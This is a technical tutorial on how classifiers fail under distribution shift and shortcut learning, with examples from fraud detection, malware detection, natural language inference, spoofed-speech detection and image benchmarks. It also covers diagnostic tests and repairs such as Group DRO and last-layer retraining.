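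The last condition prevents a version of the single-class problem. If a team collects its malware from 2012 and its harmless apps from 2016, any feature that reveals an app's age predicts the label. A detector could score well by recognising functions that didn't exist in 2012.

*TESSERACT* also introduced a score for how well a detector lasts, the area under time. If f(k) is the detector's F1 in test period k, and there are N periods, then

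AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

A detector with an F1 of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive periods has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.62. Its AUT over the first two periods alone is 0.8, so detectors can be fairly compared by AUT only if they were tested over the same stretch of time.

Recent datasets cover much longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, tests malware detectors on their training period, on 2016–2017 and on 2018–2025. All four learning methods did well on the training period, but their performance fell sharply as the gap from it grew. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested how well models assign malware to known families, and also found later years considerably harder than random splits. Its test included only families the models had trained on, not the new ones a live system would meet.

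*ADAPT* (2025) uses five malware datasets and, in four of them, puts a validation period between training and testing. This is sensible because settings chosen on data from after the training period favour detectors that stay accurate for longer. The test periods range from about six weeks to five and a half years, so performance may decline more on one dataset than on another only because the test is longer.

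The share of malware in these datasets also changes over time. In one Android collection, it falls from 9.3% in the training period to 3.9% in the test period, which by itself lowers precision and F1. In a Windows collection, more than half of the test files are malicious, far more than on an ordinary computer. Reporting recall and the false positive rate month by month avoids both problems.

A time-ordered test can measure how much a classifier's performance decays, but it can't identify the cause. *TIF* (2025) acknowledges that splitting by date does not separate the effects of changes in Android's functions, new malware families and a different mix of apps on the market. These causes can need different fixes. A new family calls for new examples, whereas a change in the mix of apps may require only a new threshold.

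Late labels complicate these tests, as they do for fraud. Security companies may take weeks to recognise a new malicious program. *ADAPT* avoids the wait by training the detector on its own labels for new files. Like eBay's estimates for blocked payments, these labels may help in training but cannot be used to check whether the detector is right.

Differences in test design can also change which method appears best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons of algorithms for detecting network intrusions, in which a different algorithm came first each time. In one, random forests reached 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network reached 98%. Le argues that the studies' designs differed in ways that can easily move a score by more than two points, and that the conflicting results are probably weak evidence about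 the algorithms.

A team choosing a detector should therefore test the candidates on its own retraining schedule. If it retrains every month and labels arrive six weeks late, it should score each detector on the month after each retraining, using only labels that had arrived by the retraining date. The detector that scores best after three years without retraining may not be the best choice for that team.

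## Finding out which rule the model uses

Testing a classifier on data from an unseen hospital or a later month can show that it fails there, but not which rule caused the failure. Finding the rule takes other tests. The easiest needs only predictions the team already has, so it makes sense to start with that one.

### Scores inside each category

A classifier that decides only by category cannot tell fraud from genuine payments within a category. Rule B from the gift card example gives every gift card payment the same score, so its AUC among gift card payments is 0.5. Its AUC among all other payments is also 0.5, because it flags none of them. The last column of the table shows the example's mixed rule, which flags a payment if either rule A or rule B would.

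| Validation AUC | Rule B | Model A | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Gift cards only | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The overall AUC hides the problem because 78% of the pairs it compares consist of a gift card fraud and a genuine payment of another kind, and B ranks all of those correctly. The mixed rule has the best overall AUC of the three, and its problem is visible only in the gift card row.

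A model can pass this test and still contain a category rule. Suppose it ranks payments by behaviour and then adds a fixed amount to the score of every gift card payment. This doesn't change the order of the gift card payments, so the AUC within that category stays the same. But at the alarm threshold, the model will flag a far larger share of genuine gift card payments than of other genuine payments. The team should also report recall and the false positive rate for each category at the threshold it plans to use.

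Each figure should have a confidence interval, because categories can be small. Model A flags 4 of the 200 genuine gift card payments, a rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. If the model caught seven of the ten frauds in a category, its true recall there could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. When one card accounts for many payments, the interval should be calculated by resampling whole cards, because payments on the same card are not independent.

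The AUC is undefined for a category that contains only one class, so it can't be computed for 11 of the 17 dataset groups in Fomin's collection of malicious and harmless prompts. If every gift card payment in the validation set had been fraudulent, nothing in that set could have counted against rule B.

### When some categories look bad by chance

If a firm checks 40 merchant categories with 95% intervals, about two should look unusual even if the model works equally well in all of them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check for this called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the input is long", and measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property.

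1. Split the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, shuffle the yes/no values among the cases to create decoy properties that have nothing to do with the errors.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which chance would explain at most 10% of the real properties that pass, judging by how many decoys pass.
4. Report a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

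Suppose there are 40 real properties and 1,000 decoys, and 20 decoys show a difference of at least 12 points. We would then expect about 40 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.8 real properties to reach that threshold by chance. If eight real properties reach it, the estimated share of false findings is 0.8 / 8, or 10%.

Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when it took three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

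The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an older correction, did at least as well as JANUS. It ranks the properties by p-value and requires stronger evidence when more properties are tested. With the same 10% limit and holdout check, it confirmed the same six patterns. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, it reported at least one pattern in 1.4% to 1.6% of repetitions, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS.

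With samples this small, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points in two of the set-ups and 46 in the third. Even for a single category chosen in advance, distinguishing an error rate of 50% from one of 40% takes about 385 cases in each group, by a standard calculation.

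### What the suspect feature can do alone

If the team suspects that the model relies too heavily on the merchant category, it can train a model on that feature alone and compare it with the full model. In the gift card validation data, the category-only model has an AUC of 0.89, while the best possible model using both the category and A's flag has an AUC of 0.96. The category alone therefore gives 84% of the full model's improvement over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. In production, the category-only model's AUC would be about 0.53.

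The most influential uses of this test came from natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It should have done no better than always guessing the most common answer.

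| Benchmark | Commonest answer | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences. They often added "no" or "nobody" when contradicting the first sentence, and a reason or purpose when writing a sentence that only might be true. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on SNLI, but only 72.7% on the questions that the simple classifier got wrong.

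A high score on part of the input shows that a shortcut is available, not that the full model takes it. Model A, for example, ignores the category even though it predicts fraud well. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose questions that a weak model had answered correctly, either from one part of the input or by counting words and phrases, and rewrote the rest so that the right answer changed. On the 300 edited SNLI questions, a full model followed the change 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of edit. It followed the change from "neither" to "implies" only 42% of the time, so it still relied partly on the clues.

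A low score doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the answer in a pair of code words, one in each sentence, so that neither word revealed anything without the other. They also found a milder case in real data. On SNLI, a model given only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised that to 74.6%. In fraud data, the merchant category and the hour might form a shortcut together even if each looks harmless alone.

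With a language model, the team also has to separate what the model already knew from what it learned from the dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues did this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) for benchmarks that ask questions about pictures or videos. They gave a language model only the text of the questions, trained it on four fifths of the benchmark, and scored it on the remaining fifth before and after training.

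| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

On VSI-Bench, the model had learned quirks of the question templates, such as that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". MMMU had few such quirks to learn, but GPT-4o still correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the pictures, probably from general knowledge. The templates also distort training. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from the VSI-Bench templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

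### Telling validation rows from production rows

The tests so far use only labelled data from the past. Production rows usually have no labels yet, but they can show which features have changed.

1. Draw random samples of validation rows and recent production rows.
2. Remove the fraud labels and any field that trivially reveals the source, such as the date or the transaction number.
3. Train a classifier to tell which sample each row came from, and score it on rows it did not train on.
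4. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, look at which features it uses and compare their distributions in the two samples.

Lucas and colleagues used this method to compare days of card payments in Belgium. A high AUC shows that the inputs differ, but the difference may not matter. If the bank changed how it rounds amounts, the classifier could reach an AUC close to 1 while the fraud model worked as well as before.

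A low AUC doesn't rule out a serious problem either. In the gift card example, gift cards make up 10% of validation payments and 5% of production payments. Rule B's precision falls from 80% to 2%, but even a classifier that uses both the category and A's flag would have an AUC of only 0.53, because most payments look the same in both samples. With this many rows, though, the difference between the samples is much too large to be chance.

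The combination of features is more revealing than either feature alone. Gift card payments that A flags make up 5.6% of the validation set and 0.17% of production. The team would see this 33-fold drop, which suggests that gift card fraud has become much rarer, before any production labels arrived. Without a behavioural feature like A's flag, the team would see only that gift cards had become half as common.

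### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

To check whether a model relies on a feature, the team can change that feature and see whether the predictions change. It might relabel every gift card payment as a grocery purchase, leave the other fields alone and run the model again. On the validation set, rule B's decisions would change on 1,000 payments and model A's on none. Unlike the retention measure in the previous section, this test requires no retraining.

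This test also works on unlabelled production data. The mixed rule flags all 5,000 gift card payments in production, but after the edit it would flag only 168 of them. The other 4,832 alarms depend entirely on the category.

An edit can produce an input that could never occur, such as a €4,000 purchase relabelled as a car park fee or a grocery purchase from a merchant called "Gift Card Store". The model never trained on such cases, so its response may be little evidence of how it treats real ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* that masking part of an image can create unnatural samples, and they instead fill the gap with blurred, smoothed or averaged versions of the image.

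Several precautions help:

- Change linked fields together, such as the category, the merchant's name and the merchant number.
- Swap in only values that occur in real payments with similar amounts and times.
- Make a control edit that should not matter, and compare the two effects.
- For text, have one person write the edit and another check the new label without seeing the old one, as Srikanth and Rudinger did.

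Changing linked fields together also guards against false reassurance. If the model recognises gift cards by their round amounts of €25 or €50, changing only the category field will have no effect, and the model will seem not to use the category.

### Which features to label first

The comparison with production shows whether a feature has shifted, and the edits show whether the model relies on it. The team can use both results to decide where to spend its labelling budget.

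| | Model relies on the feature | Model ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency has changed** | Label production cases with this feature first | Probably harmless for this model |
| **Frequency is stable** | Label a small sample, because the link with fraud may have changed | Least urgent |

A result in the top left cell is a reason to investigate, but it isn't conclusive. A's behavioural signal also falls in that cell, even though it still works in production. A flags a smaller share of payments in production because fraud is rarer there.

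The bottom left cell is easy to overlook, but in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show why it matters. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and then tested the networks on three kinds of data.

| Test data | Images with watermark | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 50% | 0.92 |
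| Watermark equally common on cats and dogs | 50% | 0.79 |
| No watermarks | 0% | 0.86 |

The most damaging change left the watermark's overall frequency at exactly 50%, so comparing frequencies alone would not have revealed it. Removing all the watermarks would have been obvious, but did about half as much damage.

Only labels from production can confirm that a feature's link with the answer has changed, but a few are enough to confirm a large change. In the gift card example, 20 randomly chosen gift card payments from production would be enough. At the validation rate, about 16 would be fraudulent, while at the production rate, two out of three such samples of 20 would contain no fraud. The team still has to wait for those labels, and if rule B is already blocking gift card payments, the team has to let some through.

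### A worked case: detecting fake voices

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence to investigate whether programs that detect synthetic speech fail on new recordings because they learned a shortcut or only because the conditions are harder.

They distinguish three sources of what a detector hears:

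- Z, the traces that speech synthesis itself leaves in the sound.
- C_d, side effects of how somebody produced a particular set of fakes, such as unusually short silences.
- C_i, effects of the channel, such as a telephone line, which have nothing to do with whether a voice is real.

If Ẑ is the detector's internal representation of a recording, the ideal detector satisfies

Ẑ ⊥ (C_d, C_i) | Z,

which means that once Z is known, the side effects and the channel make no difference to the representation. Rubio and colleagues speak of a shortcut when two conditions hold. C_d must be associated with the label in the training data, and the representation must depend on C_d even after accounting for Z. Ordinary domain shift, by contrast, is a change in conditions such as C_i, and it hurts almost any detector.

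To check the first condition, they measured eleven acoustic properties in recordings from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. In the 2019 data, properties of the silences separated real voices from fake ones well. The separation weakened in the 2021 data and almost vanished in the evaluation data of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silences.

To check the second, they edited the 2019 and 2021 test recordings, sometimes only the fakes and sometimes all of them.

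| Property | Edits |
|---|---|
| Silence | Four seconds of silence or white noise, before or after the speech |
| Frequencies | Removing 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz; resampling to 8 kHz |
| Noise and loudness | White noise at three levels; two changes of peak volume |

They measured the effect by the relative rise in detection cost, a weighted sum of both kinds of error:

δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before.

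All five detectors combined a large pretrained speech network with the same kind of classifier. The RB detectors trained with a standard method that adds noise to the recordings. The DA detectors trained with a wider set of changes, including trimmed silences. Detectors labelled 19 trained on the 2019 data alone, and those labelled 24 also trained on ASVspoof 5 data. The table shows the effect of adding four seconds of noise before the speech in the 2019 test. The costs after the edit are calculated from the published figures.

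| Detector | Cost before | δ, fakes edited | Cost after | δ, all edited | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19, pretrained part frozen | 0.109 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| RB-19 | 0.004 | 65.95 | 0.27 | 65.29 | 0.27 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | 18.83 | 0.12 | 18.39 | 0.12 |
| DA-19 | 0.203 | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| DA-24 | 0.261 | −0.27 | 0.19 | 2.47 | 0.91 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that RB-19 relies on silence as a shortcut, that more training data did not remove this reliance, and that the DA detectors do not share it. The evidence that RB-19 uses the shortcut is strong. Noise added before the speech might have pushed the speech outside the roughly four seconds of audio that the detectors analyse, but silence added after the speech also raised RB-19's cost, to about 0.18.

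The other two conclusions look weaker in absolute terms. RB-19's δ is very large mainly because its original cost was close to zero. The extra data cut the RB detector's cost after the edit from 0.27 to 0.12. Adding noise in front of all the recordings raised DA-24's cost by 0.64, more than twice the rise for RB-19, so DA-24 has the problem too. Even after the edit, RB-24 did better than either DA detector did on untouched recordings.

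For RB-19 with noise before the fakes, δ falls from 65.95 in the 2019 test to 0.67 in the 2021 test. Rubio and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut no longer had much effect. But the cost before the edit was higher in 2021, at 0.302, so a δ of 0.67 still meant an absolute rise of 0.20, compared with 0.26 in 2019. Teams using this kind of test should report the cost before and after each edit, not only the ratio δ.

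For contrast, the researchers looked at phone and internet-call compression in the 2021 data, an example of C_i. It affected RB-19 and DA-19 about equally, with δ values of 0.81 and 0.68 for one common mobile phone format. They treat such similar losses as a sign of domain shift. That is reasonable when the detectors had different chances to learn the shortcut, but a shortcut they had all learned would produce the same pattern. For example, removing frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings made every detector perform much worse. The researchers think this erased real traces of synthesis, but their test cannot rule out a shared shortcut in that range.

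### Groups that nobody recorded

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular rule first. Often the data has no label for the group of cases on which the model does badly, such as X-rays from one badly adjusted machine. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes cannot find such groups.

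Slice discovery programs search automatically for groups of cases where the model makes many errors. A typical program converts each case into a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, then looks for clusters with many errors. A person looks at examples from each cluster and tries to say what they have in common. The program should quickly find a cluster made up entirely of gift card payments if it is run on rule B's errors on genuine payments.

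Finding the rule is harder with real data. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (*Domino*, 2022) built 1,235 tests, each with a known group of examples on which a model did badly. Their program found the group in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

People may also fail to understand a cluster they have found. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed clusters of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector failed. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object.

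| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another program | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a cluster's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all clusters from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the errors within a group, so a person sees the photographs of, say, broccoli on pizza that the detector got wrong but not the many it got right. Three students described each cluster and agreed on only a quarter of them. Every description therefore needs checking on new cases that fit it, including those the model classified correctly.

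Recent programs score better on standard tests. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several programs on four image datasets with known problem groups. For each group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table shows the average share for one type of model.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Simple clustering |
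|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

CB-SLICE works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark wing" or "lake", and then use them to choose a class. Training such a model normally requires images labelled with those concepts. CB-SLICE also has an advantage because it searches only misclassified images, where the problem groups are already common. The measure overstates how well every program would work in practice, because it uses the correct answer to pick the best cluster, whereas a real user has to guess which clusters matter.

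Researchers prefer this kind of measure to recall because a program may split one known group into several clusters or merge two groups, as *GH-ESD* (2025) explains. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public collection of 886 tests that covers misleading correlations, rare groups and wrong labels. But *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard way to evaluate these programs, and notes that real problem groups have no list of right answers. It also found that fixing one group improved the model on overlapping groups, so several clusters may come from the same fault.

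A cluster search can also miss a group completely. If the numbers that describe each image come from the failing network, they may leave out the irregularity that causes the failure, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*.

### Why a highlighted region is weak evidence

Attribution maps seem to show more directly which rule a model uses. They colour each part of an input by how much it supposedly contributed to the prediction. In a well-known example from 2019, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures that a network had to sort into horses and cars, and the watermark was indeed more common in one class.

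Clark and colleagues also used their watermark experiment to test whether such maps can be trusted. They trained some networks on images where the watermark helped tell cats from dogs, some on images where it was equally common on both, and some on images without watermarks. If the maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly in the maps for the first group.

Five popular attribution methods each gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods gave the watermark even more importance in networks that had never seen one in training, and a simple edge detector that uses no information from the network also picked it out.

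Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight visually striking features. When they reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, some methods gave the same watermark less importance than the plain image underneath. The study tested only one standard type of network, with default settings, so other combinations may do better. But the 2019 map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had ignored it.

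Maps are still useful for suggesting what to test. Chen and colleagues describe the common gradient-based maps as only weakly faithful to the model, and instead search for the regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards a rival class. Removing a region is an edit of the kind described above. A team with an ordinary map can test the bright region in a similar way. It should replace that region in images from both classes, do the same to an equally striking region elsewhere, and compare how far the predictions move.

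## Choosing a repair and releasing the model safely

If fraud has only become rarer, the team can correct the model's probabilities with one multiplication. Fixing a shortcut rule takes more work because the team needs new production labels, a different training method, or both.

### Correcting for rarer fraud

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a payment is fraudulent into two factors:

P(fraud | x) / P(genuine | x) = [p(x | fraud) / p(x | genuine)] × [P(fraud) / P(genuine)].

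Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The *prior correction* therefore multiplies the model's predicted odds by the ratio of the class odds in production to the class odds in the training data.

In the gift card example, the class odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the ratio is 1/11. Dividing model A's odds by 11 turns its validation precision of 79.5% into the 26.1% calculated earlier for production.

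The correction also works on single payments. A score of 90% has odds of 9:1, which the correction changes to 9:11, or 45%. The payments keep their order, so the AUC stays the same. But to flag every payment that is more likely than not to be fraudulent, the bank must raise the alarm threshold on the uncorrected scores from 50% to 92%.

A model trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments needs the same correction. If 1% of payments in production are fraudulent, a payment the model scores at 90% has about an 8% chance of being fraudulent.

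### Why the standard corrections miss rule B

Importance weighting is the usual correction for covariate shift. It gives each validation case the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), so payment types that are more common in production than in validation count for more. Gift cards make up 10% of validation payments and 5% of production payments, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and every other payment gets 1.06.

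Rule B flags only gift cards. All its alarms have the same weight, so its estimated precision stays at 80%.

| Forecast for rule B in production | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by category | 80% | 65% |
| Weighting by category and A's flag | 57% | 62% |
| Correcting for the fraud rate | 26.7% | 80% |
| Actual result | 2% | 10% |

Weighting by category assumes that 80% of gift card payments are still fraudulent, when the true figure is 2%. Correcting for the fraud rate assumes that 80% of frauds still involve gift cards, when the true figure is 10%. After weighting by category, B would still lead A in accuracy, 96.9% to 96.3%.

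A few labelled production cases would reveal the change. Among 200 random gift card payments, about 4 would be fraudulent instead of 160. Estimating B's recall takes more labels because the frauds it misses are spread thinly over all other payments. A sample of 2,000 of those other payments would contain about 19 frauds, which would put B's recall between 7% and 15%.

These labels can also correct a model that uses both the category and A's flag. The odds of fraud fell by a factor of 196 for gift cards and 2.4 for everything else. Applying the prior correction separately within each category gives a fraud probability of 42% for a gift card payment that A flags and 0.6% for one that it doesn't, which match the true production rates. This works because fraudsters in the example behave the same way as before within each category. The correction can't fix B, which has no signal other than the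 category.

### Breaking the link in the training data

The most direct repair for a shortcut is to collect data in which it doesn't predict the label. In the gift card files, 80% of gift card payments are fraudulent, compared with 2.2% of the rest. Adding 35,000 genuine gift card payments would make the two rates equal. This should be feasible, because the stream the files came from contained 39,200 such payments, and genuine payments are much easier to find than fraudulent ones.

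If the team can't collect more cases, it can discard some until every combination of category and label is equally common. The smallest combinations have 200 payments each, so the balanced set would have only 800 of the original 10,000. On that set, A is right 84% of the time and B 50%.

Researchers often test repairs on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Discarding images until the groups are equal in size leaves only 224. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists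 a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on a balanced set made this way, against 74.9% for ordinary training on all the images.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the data but changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group:

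min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, g for a group and ℓ for the loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient algorithm for this. It starts with an equal weight q_g for every group and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training case from it.
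2. Calculate the model's loss on that case and multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on that case, with a step proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model learns more from them.

Group DRO can fail with large networks. Once a network has memorised all 56 waterbirds on land, that group has almost no training loss, so increasing its weight has little effect on training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% when the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Stopping training early, or strongly penalising large network weights, raised the Group DRO figure to between 87% and 88%.

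The next table gives worst-group accuracy after more careful tuning. Upweighting is importance weighting applied to training, with rare groups counting for more.

| | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour; shortcut: gender) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (shortcut: words like "never") | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

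Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting made the MultiNLI result slightly worse, and Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised one rare group, which made results worse for the others.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the right features but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained with no birds on the "wrong" background. Both networks could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the scenery.

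Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only the network's last layer, which combines the features into a decision:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it and discard the last layer.
3. Take equal numbers of cases from every group in a held-out set.
4. Fit a new last layer to those cases by logistic regression.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced samples and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The retraining takes minutes, whereas Group DRO requires training the whole network again for each setting the team tries.

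Later work found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the held-out data was usually better balanced than the training data. When the balance was the same, retraining brought no improvement. A bank that retrained the last layer on more payments from the gift card files should therefore expect the model to learn the gift card rule again.

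The method also depends on the right features reaching the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard them in earlier layers. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives the most recent comparison. It includes Just Train Twice, which trains a first model, gives extra weight to the cases that model got wrong, and trains again. The shortcuts in the UrbanCars dataset are the background and an object beside the car, and the shortcut in the Spawrious dataset is the location. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

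| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.6% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 71.2% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 49.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 53.7% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 26.6% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

DFR is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and performs best on four of the five benchmarks. But researchers built these benchmarks around known shortcuts. On the prompt classifiers described earlier, whose shortcuts were harder to identify, seven repairs changed accuracy on unseen datasets by less than two points.

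### Choosing among the repairs

A team that tunes a repair on the original validation data will usually choose settings that undo it. Model A already scores lower than B on that data, 95.2% to 96.0%, and any setting that weakens the gift card rule will seem to make the model worse. The same would happen on Waterbirds, where average accuracy is 97.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with Group DRO.

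In 2020 many researchers still didn't say how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for coping with new kinds of data is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose among its versions. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Ordinary training, carefully tuned, matched or beat the best specialised methods. They described three ways to choose:

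- **Pool validation cases from all the training sources.** This assumes that production resembles those sources, so a shortcut they share will survive.
- **Hold out each source in turn.** This assumes that production is like one more source of the same general kind.
- **Use labelled cases from the target.** In a benchmark this is close to cheating, and they allowed each algorithm only 20 looks.

A payment firm can legitimately use the third method if it has labelled some production payments, but it needs a second sample for the final estimate. If it has no labelled production payments, it can use the balanced set of 800 payments, on which A's worst-group accuracy is 70% and B's is zero.

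Such a set needs enough cases in its smallest group, because with only ten, a worst-group accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repairs on images, deliberately using little data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. It found that the shortage of minority cases made tuning and the choice of model unreliable.

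The most consistent repair in that study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an image generator to change each training picture just enough to reverse the model's decision. If the true class hasn't changed, according to an expert or an unbiased model standing in for one, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label. This creates the missing minority cases, even if the training data contain none. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

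### When a repair covers only some of the shortcuts

Repairs that edit training cases have two weaknesses, which Alavi analyses mathematically. The edits may cover only some of the shortcuts, and the *validator*, which checks whether an edit preserved the true label, may make mistakes.

In Alavi's model, one core signal agrees with the label with probability p, and shortcut j agrees with it with probability ρ_j. The strength of a signal is its log-odds, s = ln[p / (1 − p)], or the same with ρ_j for a shortcut. The team covers a shortcut by replacing it with random values in the training data, so that the model learns to ignore it. Alavi proves that, where the core signal is right, the trained model classifies a group correctly exactly when

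s_core + (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that disagree) > 0.

Suppose behaviour predicts fraud correctly 80% of the time, the merchant category 90% and the country 85%. Their strengths, in log-odds, are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.73. For payments on which only the country misleads, the sum is 1.39 + 2.20 − 1.73 = 1.86, so the model gets them right. If the team covers the category, the sum falls to 1.39 − 1.73 = −0.34 and the model gets the same payments wrong, because the category had been compensating for the country. Covering both shortcuts corrects the error on these payments.

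Covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although some additions can harm particular groups. The team can leave some shortcuts uncovered as long as the core signal is stronger than all of them combined.

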